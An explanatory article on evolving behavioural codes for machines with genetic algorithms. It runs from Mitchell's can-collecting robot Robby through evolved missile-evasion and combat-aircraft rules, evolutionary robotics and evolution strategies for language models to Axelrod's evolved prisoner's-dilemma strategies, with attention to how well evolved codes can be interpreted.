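# Evolving behavioural codes for autonomous machines with genetic algorithms, and the cost to interpretability

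## How does a genetic algorithm evolve a code of behaviour?

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, picks parents mainly from the higher scorers, and makes new candidates by recombining the parents and changing the result at random. Engineers have used it for circuit layout, job scheduling and aircraft design. They can also use it to produce a machine's behavioural code, which is whatever determines the machine's action in each situation. The code may be a lookup table, a set of rules, a program, the weights of a neural network (the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another) or a written list of norms. Evolved codes sometimes score higher than handwritten ones, but they tend to be hard to explain because nobody chose their parts for a reason.

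John Holland first described genetic algorithms in the 1960s and developed them with students and colleagues at the University of Michigan. According to Melanie Mitchell's overview *Genetic Algorithms* (1995), Holland wanted to understand how adaptation works in nature and to bring its mechanisms into computers, and his 1975 book treats the algorithm as an abstraction of biological evolution. Researchers still use biological terms. The string or structure that encodes a candidate is its genome, a single position in the string is a gene, and the score that decides which candidates become parents is the fitness function. In the early 1990s John Koza applied the same method to computer programs and called it genetic programming.

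### Robby's 243 genes

Mitchell's own teaching example is a simulated robot named Robby, which comes from her book *Complexity: A Guided Tour* and reappears in the lectures she recorded for Complexity Explorer, the online course site of the Santa Fe Institute. Robby moves around a walled grid of 10 by 10 squares. About half of the squares hold an empty soda can, and the task is to pick up as many as possible in a limited number of steps. (The inspiration was Herbert, a real robot that collected soda cans in the offices of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab in the 1980s.)

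Robby senses only the contents of its own square and of the squares to the north, south, east and west, and it has no memory. At each step it can take one of seven actions: move in one of the four directions, move in a random direction, stay put, or try to pick up a can. Robby earns 10 points for picking up a can, loses 1 for trying to pick up a can in an empty square, and loses 5 for walking into a wall.

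A square can be empty, hold a can, or be a wall. Five squares with three possible contents each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 situations, and a complete behavioural code, which Mitchell calls a strategy, lists one action for each. If the situations are kept in a fixed order, the code can be written as a list of actions alone. Mitchell numbers the actions from 0 to 6 (north, south, east, west, stay put, pick up, random move), so a whole code is a string of 243 digits.

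To find the right digit, Robby's program turns the situation into a number. Write 0 for an empty square, 1 for a can and 2 for a wall, and take the squares in the order north, south, east, west, own square. The position in the string, counting from zero, is then

$$n = 81N + 27S + 9E + 3W + C,$$

where C stands for Robby's own, current square. Take a situation that Mitchell uses in Complexity Explorer: walls to the north and west, a can to the east, nothing to the south or underfoot. That gives 162 + 0 + 9 + 6 + 0 = 177. In Mitchell's example the code happens to store "move west" there. Robby hits the wall, bounces back to the same square, finds itself in the same situation, looks up the same digit and hits the wall again, and after three steps its score is −15. In a highly evolved genome that the philosophers Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, in *Understanding non-modular functionality*, print in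 full, the digit at position 177 is a 2. Robby moves east, onto the can.

With seven choices at each of 243 positions, there are 7^243 possible codes, or about 10^205, far too many for any computer to try. Many of the situations can't occur, however, because Robby never stands inside a wall and, on a grid ten squares wide, never has walls on opposite sides. That leaves eight combinations for north and south, eight for east and west and two for Robby's own square, so only 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 situations can arise. The program never reads the other 115 genes. That still leaves 7^128 codes, or about 10^108, and the longest run that Mitchell describes, 200 codes over 1,000 generations, scores at most 200,000 of them.

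### One generation, step by step

The run begins with noise. The program writes 200 strings of 243 random digits, and most of the resulting robots behave absurdly.

Next comes the scoring. The program loads each code into Robby and runs it through a number of cleaning sessions, each with a fresh random scatter of cans. If in session k the robot picks up c_k cans, grabs e_k times at an empty square and hits a wall w_k times, the fitness of genome g over K sessions is

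$$F(g) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(10c_k - e_k - 5w_k\right).$$

Scores are averaged over sessions because a single session is a poor measure of a code. The number of cans on the grid varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 5, or 50 points. Even for a robot that collects every can, the average over 20 sessions still has a standard deviation of about 11 points. A code can therefore rank above a slightly better one by luck, and the highest score in a generation usually overstates how good that code is.

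The program then picks parents. Mitchell's lecture describes the choice as random but weighted, with fitter codes more likely to be drawn. Her version in NetLogo, a language for simulating many simple agents, uses tournaments. It draws 15 codes at random from the population, takes the best as one parent, and repeats the draw for the other. In a population of 100, the top code enters about 15% of tournaments and wins all of them, while the 14 worst codes can never win. Selection uses only a code's total score, not its individual genes, so a gene spreads because it was in a code that did well.

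Crossover combines the two parents by copying everything before a random point in the string from one parent and everything after it from the other. The NetLogo version also keeps a second child, made of the two leftover parts. Mutation follows, in which each gene in each child has a small probability of being replaced by a random action. The children then replace the parents as the new population, and the scoring starts again.

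The first nine genes of Robby's string are enough to show both operators. They cover the cases in which north, south and east are all empty, and only the western square and Robby's own square vary. Every third gene covers an impossible situation in which Robby is inside a wall. Parent A below works well when the western square is also empty, while parent B works well when that square holds a can or a wall. The program cuts both strings after the third gene.

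| Gene | West | Own square | Parent A | Parent B | Child 1 | Child 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | empty | 2 (east) | 4 (stay) | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | empty | can | 5 (pick up) | 0 (north) | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | empty | impossible | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | can | empty | 4 (stay) | 3 (west) | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | can | can | 4 (stay) | 5 (pick up) | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | can | impossible | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | wall | empty | 3 (west) | 1 (south) | 1 | 3 |
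| 7 | wall | can | 6 (random) | 5 (pick up) | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | wall | impossible | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Child 1 has inherited the good half of each parent's string, and the evolved genome in Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's article begins with the same sequence, 254355153. Child 2 has inherited the bad halves, so it stands still on an empty patch for the rest of the session and will probably leave no descendants.

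Suppose a mutation changes gene 6 of child 1 from 1 to 3. Whenever Robby has a wall to the west and nothing else nearby, it now walks into the wall repeatedly, losing 5 points each time. Changing gene 2 from 4 to 0 would have no effect, because the program never reads that gene. Most mutations are harmful or have no effect, like these two. Selection removes the harmful ones and copies the rare useful ones.

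Crossover almost always keeps adjacent genes together, because the cut falls between them only once in 242 times. Genes for two situations that differ only in what lies to the north are 81 places apart, so the cut separates them about one time in three. Which behaviours are inherited together therefore depends partly on the arbitrary order in which the designer listed the squares, and this matters to anyone who later tries to read the code.

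Accounts of Robby give mutation rates that differ by a factor of ten. Fletcher (2010), in *Exploring Complexity In Science and Technology*, slides for a course that used Mitchell's book, gives 0.005 per gene. In *Lab 4*, Fletcher (2010) has students run the algorithm at that rate with 200 codes, 200 moves per session and crossover for every pair. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen give 0.05. The rates probably differ because Mitchell's page for the code, *Robby The Robot Genetic Algorithm*, offers separate versions in C and NetLogo. The NetLogo program on Complexity Explorer starts with a mutation rate of 0.05 and a population of 80, and another copy starts with 0.01 and 100. A child carries on average 1.2 mutated genes at a rate of 0.005 and about 12 at 0.05. In a lecture, Mitchell describes changing "a few random positions", which fits the lower rate much better.

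A more important difference is that the NetLogo program gives Robby 100 actions per session instead of 200. Picking up 50 cans takes 50 of those actions, which leaves 50 moves to get around a grid of 100 squares, so a score near 500 is practically out of reach. Mitchell's published results come from the C version.

Crossover and mutation have different roles, and Fletcher's lab sheet has students switch off each in turn to see the difference. A starting population of 200 random strings almost certainly contains every action at every position (the chance that a given action is missing from a given position is about 4 in 10^14). Crossover can recombine these actions into better codes, but selection reduces the variety, because codes that leave no children don't pass on their genes. Once an action has vanished from a position throughout the population, only mutation can bring it back.

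### What the evolved code scored

In the run that Mitchell walks through in Complexity Explorer, the best code in the random first generation averaged −81. On the grid that she shows, Robby walks down, meets a wall and spends the rest of the session hitting it. By generation 10 the best code scored 0 by standing still, which beat everything else in the population, so it left the most offspring. Around generation 200 the best score had reached about 240, with a robot that collected cans by an inefficient route, and at generation 1,000 it was 492. The best score stayed flat for long stretches between jumps.

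A perfect collector would earn about 500, since a grid holds 50 cans on average at 10 points each. For comparison, Mitchell had written a code by hand before running the algorithm. Under her code, the collector picks up a can if there is one in its current square, otherwise moves to a neighbouring square that has one, and otherwise moves in a random direction. This code averaged 346. The best evolved code averaged 486, as she reports in the lecture on Complexity Explorer. It scored higher partly because it sweeps the grid more systematically and partly because it sometimes leaves a can as a marker, a trick Mitchell hadn't thought of.

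Mitchell's evolved code won by 140 points after 1,000 generations of search, but she compared it with a hand-written code that she calls the simplest reasonable strategy she could think of. When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen repeated the experiment with a better hand-written code, it scored 420 and the evolved code scored 480, a margin less than half as large. The evolved codes overtook the hand-written one only after about 800 generations. Anyone who claims that evolution beats hand design should therefore say how much effort went into the hand-written code.

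### The same loop on other genomes

A genetic algorithm needs a way to write down a candidate, a way to vary what is written, and a way to score the result, so candidates don't have to be strings of digits.

The encoding closest to Robby's table is a set of rules whose conditions can leave some squares unspecified. Researchers had evolved rules for learning systems by the mid-1990s, according to Mitchell's overview. In Robby's case a rule might read "can in own square, anything elsewhere: pick up". Mitchell's three instructions become six such rules if the program applies the first rule that fits: one for picking up, four for moving towards a neighbouring can and one default. The table repeats the pick-up instruction 64 times, once for every possible situation with a can in Robby's own square. With rules, crossover can swap whole rules between parents, and mutation can alter a rule's condition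 or action, or add or delete rules. One mutation can affect many more situations than it could in the table, since a change to the pick-up rule alters what Robby does in all 64.

Programs are harder to evolve, because joining randomly cut pieces of two ordinary programs usually breaks the grammar, so the result won't run. Koza's genetic programming avoids this by treating a program as a tree, in which "if there is a can here, pick it up, else move east" has one branch for the condition and one for each outcome. Crossover swaps a branch of one parent for a branch of the other, so every child still runs. Unlike Robby's string, the tree can grow from one generation to the next. The number of possible programs rises very rapidly with their length, which later researchers report as the main difficulty with the method.

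In neuroevolution the genome is the list of a neural network's weights. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, ran a deliberately plain version of the loop on networks with more than four million weights, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. They used a population of 1,000 networks, took only the top scorers of each generation as parents, and made each child by adding a little random noise to every weight of one parent:

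$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here θ is the list of weights, ε is random noise drawn from a bell curve, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The algorithm had no crossover. Unlike Robby's algorithm, it used elitism, which means keeping an unmodified copy of the best network in every generation. To avoid picking a network that had merely been lucky, it ran the ten best through 30 extra episodes before choosing. On 13 games, the results were roughly on a par with those of three established learning methods, better on some games and worse on others. But the genes have lost the meaning they had in Robby's string, where each digit belongs to one situation, because a single weight affects the network's response to nearly every screen.

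In LLM-driven evolution, the most recent variant, the genome is a piece of text, usually a program. The system prompts a large language model to improve on one or more high-scoring parents, then runs and scores the result. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes this arrangement in three well-known systems: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, and the open-source OpenEvolve. FunSearch keeps its programs in separate sub-populations, or islands. OpenEvolve also uses islands, with occasional migration between them, and keeps an archive of the best program of each of many types so that the search doesn't settle on one idea. *EvoMaestro* (2026) distinguishes this approach from older methods because the model generates variants through prompting rather than by manipulating syntax. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which traces this line of work back to Koza, mentions searches that evolve natural-language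 instructions for language models, and a written list of norms could serve as a genome in the same way.

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved short Python programs that land a simulated spacecraft. Unlike Robby's mutations, which are blind, the changes to these programs came from a language model. The population held ten programs, and fitness was the average reward over ten landings. They compared several ways of prompting the model. Two methods whose prompts had no feedback on why a program failed averaged rewards below 10 after about 45 calls to the model. A third, which added statistics on the landings, typical failures and hints about the task, reached 67.

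With 200 calls, the best program, which was 59 lines long, landed successfully in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for a neural network trained by a standard method. The network earned a higher average reward, 214 against 144. However, the 70% is for the single best program, and if the success rates are based on ten episodes, as the fitness scores are, the two rates differ by one landing.

The changes a language model makes from one version to the next are more modest than the results suggest. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems that use language models to evolve programs, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming, and sorted every edit into one of nine types. The most common was adjusting numerical constants. Each change to a program's overall design was more likely to raise the score,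 but the systems made fewer of these changes. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the same run had deleted earlier. Each run went through 100 rounds, but the winning program was a median of only six edits from its starting point in mathematics and four in competitive programming, so most of the search did not lead to the winning program.

### How gradient training differs

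Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent rather than evolution. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. This works only if the error varies smoothly with the weights. Robby's table can't be adjusted this way because its entries are separate actions. No action lies halfway between "move north" and "pick up", so it makes no sense to move a 0 slightly towards a 5. A genetic algorithm can still be used, because it only needs to run each candidate and score it.

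Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is somewhat closer to evolution. Such and colleagues point out that its usual methods needn't differentiate the reward, which can come from any game or simulator. They do differentiate the network, to make rewarded actions more probable, so feedback attaches at least roughly to particular actions. Robby's algorithm has only the total score. A code with 127 sensible genes and one disastrous one gets a single low score, which doesn't show which gene is at fault. The algorithm finds out, in effect, by breeding many relatives of the code and seeing which do better.

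Evolution strategies are a family of methods between genetic algorithms and gradient descent. The trainer starts from one set of weights, makes many randomly perturbed copies, scores them all, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. Such and colleagues count this as a gradient method, since averaging over the perturbed copies amounts to estimating the gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) stresses that the method does not need a differentiable objective. Both descriptions are correct, because the trainer estimates the gradient from scores instead of calculating it directly.

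Evolutionary search can work on networks of modern size, although it was long expected to fail on them. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. They report that it outperformed established reinforcement learning methods in several respects, including tolerance of delayed rewards and stability of training.

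Because a genetic algorithm uses so little information, it needs many trials. Such and colleagues gave theirs a billion frames of each Atari game, five times as many as the published runs of DQN, one of the learning methods they compared it with. It still finished much sooner, taking about four hours on one well-equipped desktop computer while DQN took seven to ten days, because a genetic algorithm can score its candidates in parallel and doesn't compute gradients. This approach suits simulations, where trials are easy to run, much better than physical robots, where each trial takes time and may break something.

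### Readable, interpretable, transparent

People use these three words almost interchangeably when they complain about a machine's decisions. Evolved codes pull them apart.

Readability is how easily a person can understand each line or rule of a code. Robby's genome is readable to anyone who has the key. Each digit translates into a plain sentence such as "with a can to the west and nothing else around, move west", and a patient reader could write out all 243. The weights of a neural network are far less readable, because no single weight translates into a sentence like this.

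A code is interpretable to the extent that a person can predict what the whole code will do, say why it works, and foresee the effect of changing it. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, building on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of explanation, similarly hold that understanding a system means being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and that a feeling of insight doesn't count. The gene-by-gene translation doesn't show, for instance, how Robby's score would change if the robot always picked up a can when it stood on one.

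The two properties are easy to confuse, in part because readability is much simpler to measure. Guo and colleagues include interpretability in their assessment, but they measure it by the number of lines in the program and its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through it. These measure how hard the text is to read, not whether a reader could predict what the spacecraft will do or what would happen if someone changed one of the thresholds. A short program with clear thresholds is probably easier to understand than ten thousand weights, but that would need its own test.

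A decision system is transparent if the people who must oversee, correct or contest it can inspect it. This depends on what its owner discloses and to whom, so a system can be transparent without having the other two properties, or have them without being transparent. A company could keep a three-line rule secret, so that its engineers could interpret it perfectly but the people it affects could not inspect it. It could also publish four million weights that the public could inspect but not understand.

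Mitchell could read all 243 digits of Robby's evolved code. She had also written the algorithm that produced them and knew exactly how it had scored each candidate. Yet why the code beat her own three instructions was still "a non-trivial question to answer", she says in the lecture. She compares her position to that of biologists who have the sequence of the human genome but don't yet know what the genes do.

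## What decisions have machines been evolved to make?

Mitchell built Robby for teaching, and it matters little whether a simulated robot finds its cans. Engineers have also evolved behavioural codes for jobs in which a mistake could destroy an aircraft, and several of the best-documented attempts come from military research. They ran the evolution in simulation because most codes in a random starting population perform very badly, and the algorithm can discard a code only after it has failed at least once.

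### Thirty-two rules for dodging a missile

*Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz, 1990) describes SAMUEL, a system from the US Naval Research Laboratory that evolved tactics for a simulated plane under missile attack. The missile starts out faster than the plane but loses speed whenever it manoeuvres, and it falls if it gets too slow. The plane can turn more tightly. It controls only its rate of turn, which has nine settings, and it bases each choice on six readings: its own last turn, the time since it detected the missile, and the missile's distance, bearing, heading and speed.

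A table like Robby's would need an entry for every combination of readings, and there are more than 25 million of them. SAMUEL's genome is a plan of at most 32 if-then rules, each of which covers a range of values for each reading. One rule, for example, sets a 90-degree turn if the missile is between 500 and 1,400 units away, 4 to 14 seconds have passed since detection, and three other conditions hold. The simulator returns a single number at the end of each encounter:

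$$\text{payoff} = \begin{cases} 1000 & \text{if the plane escapes} \\ 10t & \text{if the missile hits at second } t. \end{cases}$$

The partial payoff helps early in a run, when most plans fail, because a plan that survives twelve seconds scores higher than one that survives three. A plan's fitness is its average payoff over 20 encounters, minus a baseline roughly one standard deviation below the population's mean. Plans below the baseline leave no offspring.

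Robby's algorithm sees only a code's total score, but SAMUEL also keeps a record for each rule. After every encounter with payoff r, it updates the rules that it used:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-c)\mu + cr, \qquad v \leftarrow (1-c)v + c(\mu-r)^2, \qquad \text{strength} = \mu - \sqrt{v}.$$

Here μ is the rule's estimated payoff, v is the variance of that estimate, and c is a small constant, 0.01 in these experiments. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean heavily penalises unreliable rules. If half of a rule's encounters end in escape and half in a hit at second 10, its payoffs have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 450, so its strength is 100. A rule whose encounters all end in a hit at second 10 has the same strength. When applicable rules disagree, the program picks an action at random, with odds set by the strongest rule for each action.

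Crossover divides the rules of two parent plans between two children, keeping each rule whole, and is designed to keep together rules that fired one after another in a successful escape. Without crossover, the plans were significantly worse throughout the run. The researchers also tried three ways of splitting 2,000 simulated encounters per generation. With 20 plans and 100 encounters each, scores rose fast and then levelled off as the small population lost variety. With 500 plans and 4 encounters each, scores rose more slowly at first but eventually matched those from 100 plans with 20 encounters each, the setting the researchers adopted.

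Two years later Schultz and Grefenstette, in *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported that random turning escaped the missile about 31% of the time, while plans evolved for 50 generations escaped about 82% of the time. In a dogfight against a plane with fixed rules, the success rate rose from 40% to 83%. The largest gain was for a simulated underwater vehicle crossing a field of 25 mines with a crude, noisy sonar. Its success rate rose from 8% to 96%. Without further evolution, the best code still got through 91% of the time when the mines drifted, but only 46% when there were twice as many mines.

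None of these gains was measured against a serious human design. The 8% came from a handful of rules that Schultz and Grefenstette wrote as a seed, because a vehicle moving at random would never reach its goal and the algorithm would have had no successes to build on. The rules didn't even set a speed. The dogfight opponent was probably weak too, since it lost to random turning 40% of the time.

The team chose a rule language close to ordinary if-then statements partly so that people could add expert knowledge to a plan and partly so that they could explain the result to human operators. Anyone can read a SAMUEL rule. Why a whole plan works is harder to say, and Grefenstette and colleagues listed an explanation of it among their future projects. One difficulty is that when no rule fits a situation completely, the program uses whichever fits best. In the example they work through, the rule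 calls for a missile between six and nine o'clock, the recorded reading is three o'clock, and the rule fires anyway. (This may be a misprint, since their interpretation has the missile behind the plane.)

### From the simulator to the machine

A code evolved in a simulator may depend on quirks of the simulator. Grefenstette and colleagues measured this by training plans for a plane evading a missile under one set of conditions and testing them under another. In some runs the missile always started 1,000 units away, aimed straight at the plane, at a speed of 700. In others its distance, heading and speed varied by up to 20%. Plans trained on fixed starts did well on those starts, but their success fell steadily as the starts became more varied. A plan can succeed on a fixed start by timing alone, for instance by waiting three steps and turning hard right, but that fails if the missile comes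 in at another speed. Training on varied starts was slower and produced plans that did slightly worse on the fixed starts but stayed effective across the whole range.

Sensor noise had a similar effect. Plans evolved with perfect sensors did badly with noisy ones, while plans evolved with noise did not do significantly worse when it was removed. The researchers concluded that a simulation should be less regular than the world it represents. The 82% escape rate, however, comes from runs in which the missile always started at the same distance and speed.

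In *Learning Action Models as Reactive Behaviors* (1993), Schultz and Grefenstette described how they would move SAMUEL's rules onto wheeled laboratory robots. They expected trouble from time lags and sensor quirks that their simulator left out. They also planned to evolve collision avoidance first, freeze it, and then evolve tracking on top, since they thought a complex machine could not learn everything at once.

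By then other researchers had begun to evolve neural networks for physical robots, work now called evolutionary robotics. Floreano and Keller's 2010 review, *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describes a small two-wheeled robot in a looping maze. Eight distance sensors feed two motor units, so the genome encodes only about sixteen connection strengths. Fitness measured how efficiently the robot moved. After fewer than 100 generations, most robots in each of three populations of 80 drove without collisions.

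The robot had six sensors on one side and two on the other, and the best robots drove with the six in front, though the fitness function didn't specify a direction. They also settled at about half their top speed and stayed there for another 100 generations. The experimenters found out why by forcing them to go faster, rather than by examining the weights. The robots then crashed more often, because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and detected the walls too late.

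Another experiment ran for 200 generations on real robots, with a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps and trials that lasted 150. Fitness rewarded only wheel speed and distance from the walls. The best robots explored widely, came back to their charging spot with about 10% of the battery left, and stayed just long enough to turn round.

Floreano and Keller report that codes from simulation produced the same behaviour on physical robots in the experiments they cover. That is encouraging, but they chose experiments that researchers had carried out at least partly on real robots, mostly in their own laboratory, and the robots were simple, with few sensors. Transfer to fast aircraft is a much harder test, which engineers are still working on. In a recent US project called Have Remy, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School defined a missile-evasion scenario and shaped the training of AI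 agents on billions of simulated missions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*. By comparison, one of SAMUEL's 50-generation runs used about 100,000 encounters. Aerospace America reports that Have Remy's agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations before flying on a modified F-16. Whether or not the project used evolution, this approach is close to what the Navy team recommended in 1990 for dealing with an imperfect simulator.

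### Opponents that also evolve

SAMUEL's missile and its dogfighting opponent never changed their behaviour. Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000), in *Classifier systems in combat*, ran into the same limitation with the X-31, an experimental fighter that can keep manoeuvring after its wings have stalled. They used a learning classifier system, in which each genome is a single if-then rule and the whole population of rules forms the behavioural code. A genetic algorithm bred the rules in simulated one-on-one combat. The resulting manoeuvres let the X-31 exploit its post-stall abilities against a conventional fighter. Test pilots judged the manoeuvres favourably, which they could do without seeing the rules that produced them.

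The pilots objected that the opponent's strategy was static, so Smith and colleagues let both aircraft evolve. Both developed strategies that the researchers found interesting, but the scores became hard to interpret because of what biologists call the Red Queen effect. If both sides improve at the same rate, neither wins more often than before, and if one side does win more often, it may have improved or its opponent may have got worse.

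Floreano and Keller describe small predator and prey robots that evolved in competition with each other. The prey could move twice as fast, but the predator had a camera and could see the prey from much further away. Predators scored by catching the prey quickly, and prey by staying free. At one point the predators lost the ability to avoid walls because they nearly always caught the prey before they could hit one. The prey then learned to wait and back away, and later to race along the walls, and the predators responded by lying in wait against a wall, so no strategy lasted. The experimenters tested each robot against the best opponents of the previous five generations, which gives some protection against codes that can beat only the latest rival. A win rate against a single opponent would not have revealed that the predators could no longer avoid walls.

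### ALPHA, a tree of evolved fuzzy rules

ALPHA is a program that controls groups of simulated combat aircraft. The company Psibernetix built it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory as an opponent for pilots to train against. Its rules use fuzzy logic, in which a distance can be partly "near" and partly "far" (Ernest and Cohen, 2016, *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*). A typical rule fires a missile if the computer's confidence in the launch is moderate and the expected accuracy is very high.

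Fuzzy controllers normally become unmanageable as the number of inputs grows, because they need a rule for every combination of labels. ALPHA has more than 150 inputs, so its designers split the problem into a tree of small fuzzy systems. One branch estimates how defensively an aircraft should behave towards each threat. Its first layer turns the distance and the two aircraft's altitudes into an effective range, and its second combines that range with the threat's direction and turning rate. If each quantity has three labels, a single system with all five inputs would need 3^5 = 243 rules, while the two layers need 27 each, or 54 in total. However, the tree can miss interactions between inputs in different branches.

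The genetic algorithm trains all the small systems at the same time, but people did much of the design. They drew the tree, added doctrine and lessons from expert pilots, and wrote in the best solution to a sub-problem wherever they already knew it, so evolution alone does not explain the tree's performance. Ernest and Cohen also argue that fuzzy rules make it possible to prove by formal methods that the controller will obey safety specifications, which matters if such a program ever flies a real aircraft.

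In the analysed mission, ALPHA controls four aircraft against two, but its aircraft have shorter-range missiles and no support from a radar plane, and it doesn't know in advance how many enemies it faces. Within months of the project's start, ALPHA was consistently beating the controller the Air Force laboratory had previously used in the same simulator.

ALPHA's results against people got more attention. *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016), a release about the University of Cincinnati's part in the work, describes an assessment by Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and air combat instructor. According to IBTimes UK's *Fighter pilot AI proves unbeatable in aerial combat*, ALPHA shot Lee down in every simulation, even with handicaps on its speed, turning, missiles and sensors. Lee is a very experienced judge, but he also co-authored the 2016 paper, which describes the tests against humans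 as preliminary and more formal ones as planned.

### Evolving the training and not the code

Waymo, the self-driving car company, used evolution more indirectly. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes its collaboration with DeepMind on population-based training. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of Waymo's networks, but engineers must choose the settings that govern training, such as how far each step moves the weights. Finding good settings had traditionally taken weeks of experimentation and a lot of computing power.

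In population-based training, many copies of a network train side by side. At intervals the program evaluates them and replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones, slightly changing the new copies' settings. DeepMind calls these new copies "progeny" (SiliconANGLE, 2019). They inherit the weights their parent has learned so far as well as its settings, whereas Robby's descendants inherit nothing from their parents' experience.

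The first network that Waymo trained in this way draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo and DeepMind Mimic Evolution*. It produced 24% fewer false positives, and the method halved the time needed to find good settings. Selection affected only how the network learned. Gradient descent still set the weights, which are as hard to interpret as those of any other network. The network recognises road users but does not decide how the car should respond to them.

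### Where there is only a score

Grefenstette and colleagues explained why other methods were a poor fit for their missile problem. They had no expert examples to learn from and no theory of the missile simple enough to solve. The sensors could not distinguish many situations from one another, which ruled out methods that need to know the exact state of the world. The payoff arrived only at the end, and they expected that writing a critic to grade each turn would take about as much effort as writing the rules by hand. A genetic algorithm needs only a simulator that can score a plan.

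The same reasoning now applies to language models. Their networks are differentiable, but the score often isn't. A model may write hundreds of words to solve a problem and receive one mark for the final answer, just as the plane gets one payoff for a whole encounter. Reinforcement learning has to spread that mark over all the words. An evolution strategy scores each altered copy of the model on its whole answer, so it doesn't need to divide credit among the words. This is probably part of why Qiu and colleagues found the method more tolerant of delayed rewards. By 2026, researchers were using evolution strategies to train language models to judge what they do and don't know. The method has gone from training the dozen or so weights of a maze robot to training billions, but it still doesn't show what an individual weight does.

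### Rules, weights and the gain over hand design

| Case | What evolved | Form of the finished code | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMUEL, missile | plan of up to 32 rules | readable rules | random turning | escapes rose from 31% to 82% |
| SAMUEL, minefield | plan of rules | readable rules | rough starter rules | success rose from 8% to 96% |
| X-31 | individual rules | rules | conventional fighter with a fixed strategy | favourable verdict from test pilots |
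| ALPHA | contents of a hand-drawn tree | readable fuzzy rules | the laboratory's earlier controller | consistently better |
| Maze robots | about 16 weights | weights | random starting networks | collision-free driving |
| Waymo | training settings | weights, set by gradient descent | manual tuning | 24% fewer false positives |
| Language models | billions of weights | weights | reinforcement learning | better in several respects |

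In every row of the table, the researchers chose the form of the code before the first generation. The Navy team got rules because they gave the algorithm rules to vary, and Floreano's group got weights because they gave it a network. Nothing in the search favoured code that people could follow.

The gain over hand design is harder to establish. Among the rule systems, only ALPHA's evolved code beat a controller already in use, and ALPHA's designers had supplied much of the expertise themselves. SAMUEL's large percentages measure improvement over a poor starting point. They are good evidence that a genetic algorithm can save labour where nobody knows the right tactics, but much weaker evidence that it can beat a skilled designer who has had time to work on the problem.

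Researchers have since used the method to evolve short, readable control programs and codes of moral conduct, though for moral codes it is much less obvious what the fitness function should measure.

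## Can a moral code be evolved?

Researchers took their first workable score for something like moral conduct from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Repeating the game changes this because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves.

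### Cooperation from self-interest

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which researchers submitted programs to play the repeated game. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. In a 1987 paper, Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to test whether such a strategy could arise without a game theorist designing it.

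The genome resembles Robby's. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a strategy that remembers three rounds needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 genes, one for each possible history, each set to cooperate or defect. Six more genes supply three imaginary rounds to serve as the history at the start of the game. A code's fitness was its own average score against eight fixed programs from the tournament. In 40 runs, each with 20 codes and 50 generations, most of the successful codes behaved much like tit for tat, returning cooperation and punishing defection. Some scored well above tit for tat by exploiting weaknesses in some of the eight programs.

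Axelrod then had the evolving codes play one another. In the early generations, codes that tended to cooperate met few others that returned the favour, and selection removed them. After 10 or 20 generations reciprocating codes appeared and spread. A little arithmetic shows why a few of them are enough. In a game of 151 rounds, the length Axelrod used, two tit-for-tat players get 453 points each, and two players who always defect get 151 each. When the two types meet, tit for tat loses only the first round and finishes with 150 points to the defector's 155. If a share p of a player's opponents play tit for tat and the rest always defect, the average scores are

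$$\text{tit for tat: } 453p + 150(1-p), \qquad \text{defector: } 155p + 151(1-p),$$

and tit for tat comes out ahead as soon as p exceeds 1/299.

The fitness function counted only a code's own points, with no separate reward for cooperation, so reciprocity emerged from the search. Reciprocity also depended on the opponents. The same algorithm and payoffs produced exploiters when the opponents were eight fixed programs with weaknesses.

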